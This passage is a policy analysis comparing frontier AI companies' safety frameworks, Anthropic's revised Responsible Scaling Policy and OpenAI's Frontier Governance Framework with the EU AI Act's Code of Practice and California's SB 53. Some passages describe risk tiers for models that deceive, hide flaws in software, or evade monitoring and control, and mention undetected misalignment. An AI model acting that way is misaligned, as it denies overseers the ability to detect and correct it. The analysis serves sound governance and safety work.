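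None of the companies promised to report breaches of its framework to a public authority. Anthropic's officer had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk, and the company said it would periodically publish information about reports of possible breaches. OpenAI promised to investigate and correct breaches internally. Google DeepMind described no procedure for handling breaches.

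The Code adds little on this point, since the AI Office sees a signatory's record of lapses only if it asks. The Code does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three company frameworks set a deadline for informing any authority.

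### Where the companies went further than the Code

All three companies published their frameworks in full, whereas the Code requires at most a public summary. Regulators could therefore read the same text as everyone else. The one known exception was Anthropic's confidential list of the specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. If a signatory uses such a list to help define a tier, the AI Office should receive it under Measure 1.4.

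Anthropic made several other promises that the Code does not require:

- It would hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures. Under the Code, a company may review itself.
- It would publish changes to its policy before they took effect. A signatory can wait until five business days after confirming a change to show it to the AI Office.
- It would not impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.
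- It expected ASL-3 security to require about 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The Code asks only for "appropriate" resources.

Anthropic limited the outside check to procedure. A reviewer could have checked that the company had written every required report on time without checking whether the reports' conclusions were right.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was stricter than the Code in another way. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards for such models, which it had not yet done. Under the Code, a signatory may continue if it finds the risk acceptable, a condition that is more open to argument. However, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it might have replaced the rule before having to apply it.

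### Two comparisons with the Code

Lily Stelling also led an earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that looked for industry precedents for the Code's requirements. For each safety measure, the researchers collected relevant passages from companies' public documents, including their frameworks and model cards. They covered more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five.

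This is good evidence that most of the Code's ideas were already familiar in the industry. It doesn't show that any one company had adopted them all, because the five companies could differ from measure to measure. The study came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, but used the third draft. That draft had no yearly check on whether a company had followed its Framework, so the study doesn't cover precedents for the check in the final text. A matching passage also shows only that a company stated a policy. Stelling and colleagues did not present their work as a test of legal compliance.

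In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the Code in a series of tables. Each row covers a subject such as audit or risk modelling, with the relevant parts of the Code in the first column and a summary of each company's policy in the others. The institute found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. For Google DeepMind, it used version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, but took several governance entries from version 2.0, so that column does not show the company's policy at a single date.

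According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the three companies published its risk scenarios or complete risk models. Anthropic and OpenAI both provided for independent checks of their security, but the Code's assurance role covers all of a company's risk management. The institute also said that Anthropic's safeguards were high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. That criticism is fair, but it does not identify a gap under Measure 1.1, which requires only a high-level description.

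Matching passages by subject can be misleading. In the row on unknown risks, for example, the institute credited OpenAI with adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws, but that passage in OpenAI's document is about finding weaknesses in the company's own computer systems. It has little to do with discovering a new kind of harm that a model might cause, which is the purpose of the Code's open-ended testing.

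### Existing practice or something new?

In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". AI Frontiers called the Framework similar to existing company policies. Interface, a think tank, wrote that the Framework mirrors those policies but is more specific, for instance by requiring companies to define risk thresholds in advance.

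The disagreement is partly about scope. CSET judged the whole chapter, including risk modelling, outside testing and incident reports, while the other two described one document. CSET also considered the whole industry, citing findings that acceptable risk was almost universally undefined and that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers. The first finding fits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the second fits them poorly because all three had committed to such tests. The example from interface is not quite right for these three companies, which had defined capability thresholds in advance but had no rule connecting those thresholds to an acceptable level of risk.

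In December, Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks against general risk management criteria, not against the Code. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. So a Code made up entirely of existing practices could still have demanded much more than any company was doing. The demand would be greatest for low-scoring companies such as Cohere, which signed the Code and scored 8 per cent, if they built a model with systemic risk.

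A company that combined the best practices from every framework would have scored 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. A company without internal audit or a risk executive can copy the arrangement from a competitor or a bank. A signatory that has to explain why its overall risk is acceptable has hardly any precedent to follow, and CSET's description is accurate on this point.

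A signatory can change its Framework at any time if it gives reasons, so CSET was too optimistic in expecting that writing criteria in advance would prevent companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk shortly before a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The Code would not have forbidden the timing, although Commitment 6 might have ruled out the change itself.

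## Which requirements bind and which leave the provider a choice

The Code specifies what a signatory must write and when, but mostly lets the signatory decide how much risk is acceptable. Other requirements fall between these two, using standards such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" that the signatory applies first and the AI Office can contest. Signing the Code is voluntary, so the force of all three kinds of requirement depends on what a signatory commits to by signing.

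### What signing commits a company to

Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The Code itself "does not impose obligations", according to the European Commission's Q&A on the final text, and only helps providers meet those they already have. Article 55 gives the Code regulatory backing that early EU codes of conduct lacked at first. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a history, reports that critics often dismissed those early codes as inadequate substitutes for legislation, and that a directive on unfair commercial practices later gave them such backing.

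Signing still determines what the AI Office checks. If a company has signed, the office checks whether it has followed the Code. A company that has not signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

The Code therefore affects companies that never signed it. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, considered the final text close to a baseline for proving compliance. Latham & Watkins (2025), in *EU AI Act*, expected the AI Office to look for comparable standards from non-signatories, but argued that holding them to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

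Under the Commission's guidelines, as the news site PYMNTS reported, signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and Martino Lena both mistakenly say that it does. The AI Office therefore has no presumption to rebut, and a signatory with a weak Framework cannot defend itself by pointing to its signature.

A signatory can break the Code without breaking the Act. Suppose a company confirms its Framework three weeks late but has properly assessed and mitigated the risks from its model. The delay alone should not lead to a fine, because the deadline exists only in the Code and the Act's fines are for breaches of the Act. Those fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company can no longer offer full adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, and the AI Office has a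 reason to look more closely. The Commission may also count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine, so the company would have a weaker case for leniency if the Office then found a breach of the Act.

More serious lapses will usually break both the Code and the Act. For example, a company that released a model without assessing its risks would violate Measure 1.2 of the Code and Article 55(1)(b) of the Act. A company can also follow the Code and still break the Act, since adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Latham & Watkins warned clients that adherence does not rule out fines.

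A signatory may withdraw at any time. The European Commission's FAQ mentions no notice period or penalty. Withdrawal ends the commitments but not the duties under Article 55, so the company would then have to demonstrate compliance another way. Withdrawing during an investigation would probably achieve little, because the Commission would be investigating a breach of the Act.

The right to leave limits how far the AI Office can tighten the Code. An updated text does not bind existing signatories automatically. The office has to invite them to sign it, and some might refuse if it were much stricter. Issuing guidance is easier, because signatories accept in one of the Code's recitals that they must interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The office could therefore explain what it considers "appropriate", for example, without asking anyone to sign again.

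### Fixed acts

Some parts of the Framework duty require acts that a company has either performed or not. For each act, the table gives the wording in the final text by Samwald and colleagues and a way for the AI Office to check it.

| Act | Wording in the Code | How the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Have a Framework | "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" | See whether the company has provided one |
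| Include the required items | "the Framework will contain" | Compare the document with the list in Measure 1.1 |
| Confirm it on time | "no later than four weeks after having notified the Commission"; "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market" | Compare the date of confirmation with the notification and the launch |
| Give full access | "(unredacted) access"; "within five business days" | Compare the date of access with the date of confirmation |
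| Explain changes | "a changelog, describing how and why the Framework has been updated" | Compare the changelog with the two versions |
| Assess the Framework every year | "every 12 months starting from their placing of the model on the market" | Ask for the assessment, which the company need not send unprompted |

These requirements leave a company the least room for argument, but they do little on their own to make a model safe, because a Framework can contain every required item and still have little substance. The Code's recitals allow the level of detail in a company's documents to vary with the risk, so a short Framework is not necessarily deficient.

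Even the dates involve some discretion, because the company wrote the governance rules that determine when a Framework is confirmed.

### Standards the AI Office can contest

The final Code "stripped back" the detail on what Frameworks should include, in the words of the law firm Paul, Weiss, and relies more on general principles. Those principles depend mostly on three expressions: "appropriate", "state of the art" and "reasonable grounds".

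The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company may do this through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This standard applies to the trigger points, the risk tiers, the safety margin, the mitigations and the yearly review of the Framework.

The definition requires a measure to be both suitable and necessary. A filter that testers can get around in an afternoon is not suitable, even if many companies use it. A company can also object that a measure is not necessary, for instance by arguing that a second round of outside testing would add nothing for a model that barely differs from the last one.

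Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best available at the time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes ...". The Framework must be state of the art, and so must the provider's model evaluations, risk modelling and methods for estimating risk.

Where a measure need only be appropriate, a recital considerably narrows the provider's choice. Signatories recognise in the recital that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with a less advanced method. Few developers of a leading model could conclusively rule out that it would help with a major cyberattack. However, a recital only guides the interpretation of the commitments, and "often" allows exceptions.

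The third expression determines when a company must reassess its Framework ahead of the next scheduled review. It must do so if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The word "reasonable" suggests that the company's own opinion is not decisive. If attackers had publicly defeated the safeguards of a very similar model, a company could hardly justify doing nothing by saying it had no doubts. It could more plausibly argue that the effect on its own Framework was not material.

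A future harmonised standard for systemic risk could easily leave such questions open. A different part of the AI Act raises a similar problem by requiring certain AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without saying what that is. A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is in preparation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that this standard will help companies follow the right procedure but leave the main value judgements to them, and finally to the enforcement agencies.

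### Whether the industry sets its own bar

The definition of best practice looks circular, because it depends on what the supervised companies accept. The Code does not specify how many of them must accept a method. If they all neglect a problem, there is no best practice for it. This has nearly happened with risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined had documented a process for setting it, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it.

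The definition of the state of the art does not have this weakness, because it does not mention providers. A university, a government institute, another industry or a single company can move the forefront. Suppose three of four leading developers protect their models at RAND's security level 3 and the fourth reaches level 4. The other three can say that level 4 is not yet accepted practice, but they can hardly deny that it is closer to the forefront of technology. They would be under pressure to follow or to show that their own protection is appropriate. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and to give them to the AI Office on request.

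The higher standard also offers some protection if providers become less careful. Best practice is whatever providers accept "at any given point in time", so it could decline if several of them abandoned a safeguard together. Doing so would not by itself remove the safeguard from the forefront of technology, though they might argue that something better had replaced it.

Stelling and colleagues' scores for company frameworks give a rough idea of how much depends on the choice of standard. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored about three times as high overall as the median company.

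In practice, the standard can rise with the best performer only if other companies know what that company does, and the Code does not require companies to publish their full Frameworks. The AI Office can compare all the Frameworks and see which companies have fallen behind, but its duty of confidentiality restricts what it can tell one company about another. The Signatory Taskforce could help spread general methods without disclosing which companies they came from.

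Leading companies also have a reason not to demonstrate that an expensive safeguard works, because they may then find it hard to justify dropping it later. A recital reduces this problem slightly by stating that a more efficient method with equal or better safety results also advances the state of the art.

On balance, the definitions do more than let the industry set its own standard, at least for methods, because outsiders can identify the forefront of security, testing and risk modelling. The same is not true of how much risk is acceptable. Research can improve a company's estimate of the chance of a disaster, but it cannot establish what chance the company may impose on the public.

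### Choices left to the provider

Four important decisions remain with the provider, although it has to record each of them in the Framework:

- **Where the tiers lie.** The company has to "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" that follow a few formal rules. The Code supplies no tiers of its own.
- **How much risk is acceptable.** The company describes and justifies "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The Code sets no maximum probability or severity of harm.
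- **How to forecast.** Timeline estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The company chooses the method and the evidence, and explains its assumptions.
- **Whether outsiders have a say.** The company reports "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences its decisions to proceed.

The last of these is the freest, because the AI Office has no basis in Measure 1.1 for demanding that outsiders have any influence.

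The company has less freedom over its tiers, because they must be appropriate. For example, a Framework's only unreached tier for biological weapons might be a model that can design and produce a pandemic virus without human help. This could satisfy the formal rules, but the tier would give no warning of a model that helps a trained biologist do the same. The AI Office could reasonably argue that the tier is unsuitable for its purpose, but it could not point to the correct tier because the Code does not contain one.

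*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management. It also describes the Code as requiring thresholds for unacceptable risk and quantitative indicators. Those requirements belong to the earlier drafts, so the criticism applies more strongly to the final text.

### Measure 4.2: proceeding only if the risk is acceptable

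The choice of criteria matters most under Measure 4.2, under which signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule is strict, but each company judges whether risks are acceptable by criteria it wrote itself.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will enable an attack that kills 1,000 people. The first company's Framework sets the maximum acceptable chance at 1 in 10,000, and the second's sets it at 1 in 100. The first company has to stop or improve its safeguards, while the second can go ahead with the same risk, and both have followed Measure 4.2. Because stricter criteria bind a company more tightly, every company has a reason to write loose ones.

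The second company must still justify in the Framework how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. In the Model Report, it must explain in detail why this model meets those criteria and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office could reject the reasoning, and it could also rely directly on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their own criteria allow. But it would have to argue that a limit of 1 in 100 is too high without a figure in the Act or the Code to support it.

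Measure 4.2 binds a company to its own written framework. If a company released a model that exceeded the limit it had set, it would clearly breach the Code, and the AI Office would have the documents to prove it. The company could raise the limit beforehand, but it would have to explain the change in the changelog. Before the Code, a company that broke its own voluntary policy did not have to answer to any regulator for it.

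### The objection that companies grade themselves

In November 2026, Martino Lena argued that the Code has providers justify criteria they set themselves and leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. More evaluators would not solve this, because they would still judge models against the providers' standards.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test could mean the model was unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This is the cautious choice because it risks overestimating the model's abilities rather than missing one, but it is still a decision about which error to prefer. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI did not have to present it as a decision and that it looks like part of the method.

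The main reply is that a signatory must give the AI Office its criteria and reasons in writing. The AI Office can then look for contradictions, compare signatories and ask why one tolerates a risk that another does not. The Code also covers more of these decisions than Martino Lena suggests. A Model Report has to describe how the signatory scored its evaluations, which would include how it treated refusals, and Measure 10.1 lets the AI Office ask why the signatory chose its method.

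This answers only part of the objection. The AI Office cannot learn from a description of a scoring rule which alternatives the company considered, and it has to know which reasons to ask for. Martino Lena proposes that the office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make value judgements. Companies would remain free to decide as they wished, but they would place their decisions on this list so that the office could see which ones differ from the rest. This would make the written justifications easier to compare, though it would not give the office a standard for rejecting one.

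The reply also assumes that the regulator has enough people to examine what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In a July 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. If only 5 to 15 companies come under the systemic-risk rules, as the chairs assumed, 36 people can read every Framework carefully, but testing whether the claims in them are true takes far more work.

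### The objection to fixed rules

Many people who worry about self-grading do not want the Code to set the tiers and limits instead. Martino Lena considers it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. The signatories recognise in a recital that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations illustrates the problem. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, the drafting chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover far too many models. A fixed capability test would probably become outdated even faster. If the Code had adopted a particular set of hacking challenges in July 2025, companies might by now have to treat every new model as dangerous, or might have trained their models in ways that made the results meaningless.

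Fixed rules could also be expensive to follow. Latham & Watkins expected even the present safety chapter to require significant administrative effort, and noted that the Code's guidelines for compliance structures might conflict with companies' existing structures. More detailed rules would make such conflicts more common and would be hardest on small developers, for whom the Code's recitals call for simpler ways to comply.

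These arguments work much better against fixed methods than against fixed limits. The best way to test a model for hacking ability may change within months, but there is no reason for the number of deaths a society is prepared to risk to change as quickly. A regulator could set a maximum probability of catastrophe and leave each company to show how it stays below that limit. Immature science is also not a sufficient reason to wait, because the Code recognises the precautionary principle for risks that researchers cannot yet fully assess.

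Compliance with a numerical limit would be hard to measure, because no company can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 one. Under a fixed limit, a company that wanted to release its model could no longer choose a convenient criterion, but it could still choose convenient assumptions for its estimate. The AI Office would then have to contest the estimate instead of the criterion, and that dispute might be even more technical.

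Guidance from the AI Office is a compromise that the chairs supported. They asked the office for ongoing explanations of how companies should comply as the technology develops. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk gives such guidance for Commitment 8. Guidance on acceptable risk will be harder to write because there is much less established practice to draw on.

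## The framework documents companies have written since the Code

Only the AI Office is entitled to see a signatory's full Framework, so everyone else has to judge it by what the company publishes. Companies have published more since July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document for regulators while keeping their older voluntary policy, and Google DeepMind has revised its policy twice. So much of the new material is public more because of a California law than because of the Code.

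### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also has rules on incident reports and whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the law, partly because it lets developers decide how to implement their safety measures and spares smaller companies unnecessary burdens.

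A company can use one framework for both California and the EU, but each set of rules requires something the other does not. Publication is central to California's SB 53, while the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and its short list of causes does not include manipulation. A company that wrote its framework for California alone could therefore leave out manipulation, which is one of the Code's four specified risks.

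### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code. In December it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as its document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". According to the announcement, the framework covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon in the Code, and sabotage and loss of control. The framework also sorts models' capabilities into tiers and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The announcement did not mention harmful manipulation or the EU.

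Both gaps have since narrowed. In February 2026 Anthropic named the EU's codes of practice among the rules it addresses through public documentation "including its Frontier Compliance Framework". By 23 July 2026, when Anthropic last updated the summary on its transparency page, the framework also covered harmful manipulation. It now covers all four specified risks, so it very probably serves the EU as well as California. But Anthropic has not described it as its Framework under the Code, or as a summary of that Framework, and the word "including" means there may be other documents.

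Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by February 2026, so by then it should have given the AI Office a Framework with a tier for manipulation. Its published framework added manipulation late, but this does not prove that Anthropic broke the Code. California did not require that tier in the published text, so Anthropic may have included it in a fuller version for the AI Office.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

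Two months after publishing the compliance document, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

A table replaces it, with two sets of safeguards for each dangerous capability. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second set "unilaterally".

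The columns differ widely in the row on new biological and chemical weapons. This row covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The standard in the industry column is a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to succeed. Meeting it would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level, which Anthropic does not promise to reach alone.

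Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave reasons from its experience with the old policy. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this could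 not work when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its own fifth security level as currently unattainable. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

In their assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund explain that the old design also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

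The new version adds two kinds of publication. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including one to launch experimental security projects. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

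The Code requires an overall assessment, which none of the three leading company frameworks had in July 2025. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misaligned models from eight claims, with likelihoods given in words. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company has failed to notice. The Code allows verbal estimates, but they are hard to add up or compare between companies.

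Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; refines when a single model needs its own risk analysis |
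| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Changes the research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; limits fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

The research threshold has caused the most trouble. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means two years' progress in one year, the same definition as in version 2.2.

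Version 3.0 could also be read as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity, which need not double the pace of progress. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which the pace of progress stays constant but would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the trend might just continue. The threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. As a result, AI could do a large part of the research without triggering the second test.

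### Version 3 and the rule on acceptable risk

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, however, lets the company justify proceeding partly by marginal risk, meaning how much its models add to the danger that other developers' models already create. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to press for regulation.

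If three competitors already sold models that give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic concluded that a fourth such model would change little, version 3 could support a release. The Code would still require Anthropic to find the risk from its own model acceptable by the criteria in its Framework. Anthropic might try to write marginal risk into those criteria, but nine days after version 3.4 took effect, the AI Office told signatories to use clauses about rivals only in exceptional circumstances. A market with several careless companies is the situation Anthropic designed its marginal-risk rule for, and it is not obviously exceptional.

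Still, the two texts do not contradict each other. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to release a model, and it leaves legal requirements that differ or go further to separate documents. Anthropic can comply with both by stopping whenever the Code requires it to. But the policy is no longer a reliable guide to what the company must do in Europe.

Anthropic's own disclosures could expose a conflict. The company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to total risk. If Anthropic called a risk high in a Risk Report and kept the model on the EU market, the AI Office could compare that report with the Model Report, in which the company has to explain why the same risk is acceptable. The explanation might be sound, since a significant risk can be acceptable. But the possibility of this comparison gives Anthropic's lawyers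 a reason to want milder Risk Reports.

The policy's contents would also fall short of the Code's requirements for a Framework. It has no thresholds for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, and version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal, and suggest that Anthropic may now think these weapons unlikely to lead to a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. The Code requires measurable tiers and a description of the mitigations for each, so the compliance document has to give details that Anthropic considered premature when it wrote the policy.

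### GovAI's assessment and the pause of November 2026

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. A company that releases a model after promising not to attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expect a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway to attract much less. They also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic as a precedent for weakening their own policies, without adding anything like the Risk Reports to compensate.

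On closer study they became more positive. The old commitment was already conditional because of its clause about rivals, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Keeping the promise and then using that clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an openly weaker promise to a strong one that nobody would keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and had promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost was similar.

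Their remaining criticisms are persuasive. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when the Trust asks for it or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research threshold. The Trust gained this power after Williams and Freund wrote their critique. They suggested that the company could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for the release of very capable models. If collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign much harder for regulation.

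Events have gone against their expectations in one respect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The headline of Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also mentions a delay in training. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. He outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first, voluntary steps towards it.

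Anthropic has now paused, even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so. This counts against the most cynical reading of version 3, but it doesn't restore the old promise's condition for pausing, which outsiders could know in advance. The policy now requires a delay in only two situations: if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In any other case, the company decides when a pause begins and ends.

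### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its own document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, about nine weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI says its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is both the framework SB 53 requires and the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Framework under the Code. The unredacted text at the AI Office may therefore contain more detail on every point discussed here.

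The document has three tiers for each of three risks:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public sources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily |
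| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks; reliably evades several kinds of monitoring |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat unaided | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

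Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. All the tiers refer to capabilities, as the Code demands. It is less clear whether they are measurable. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but it does not publish them, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The document also does not state which tiers OpenAI's models have reached, so a reader cannot check whether at least one higher tier remains.

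The weapons tiers leave out nuclear and radiological threats, although the Code's specified risk includes both. OpenAI repeats its earlier argument about classified information and adds that anyone building a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to put biology first, and they could also justify a very high tier for nuclear weapons, but they do not explain having no nuclear tier at all.

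The document goes furthest beyond OpenAI's earlier policy in its treatment of loss of control. The earlier policy had tiers only for AI self-improvement, and the new document adds tiers for autonomy and deception. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The top tier is hard to test for because it describes a model that monitoring cannot reliably catch, so the company might learn that a model had reached it only after its checks had failed. Tier 2 is easier to test for because staff can instruct a model to hide flaws in a piece of software and then see whether expert reviewers find them.

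**Harmful manipulation.** The document has a heading for manipulation tiers but no tiers under it. OpenAI writes that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a company can observe in use but can hardly reproduce in a laboratory. But the argument concerns mitigation, and the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. The document also refers to "this risk tier" as subject to change, so the full Framework may contain one. If it does not, OpenAI has not met Measure 1.1 on this point.

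None of the frameworks estimates when the company's models will pass the next tier. This is the least surprising omission, because competitors would learn about future models from such a date.

**Mitigations.** The Code calls for a framework to describe the safety and security measures needed at each tier. OpenAI lists security measures such as encryption, multi-person approval and staff screening, and says it tailors its safety measures to a model's capability, but its document does not connect particular measures to particular tiers. The Preparedness Framework makes that link, though for different risks.

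OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points, but the Code requires them. OpenAI's two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. Neither would catch a dangerous ability that appeared halfway through training. On this point the full Framework needs different wording, not just more detail, because a company cannot show that it met a commitment that only says what it "may" do.

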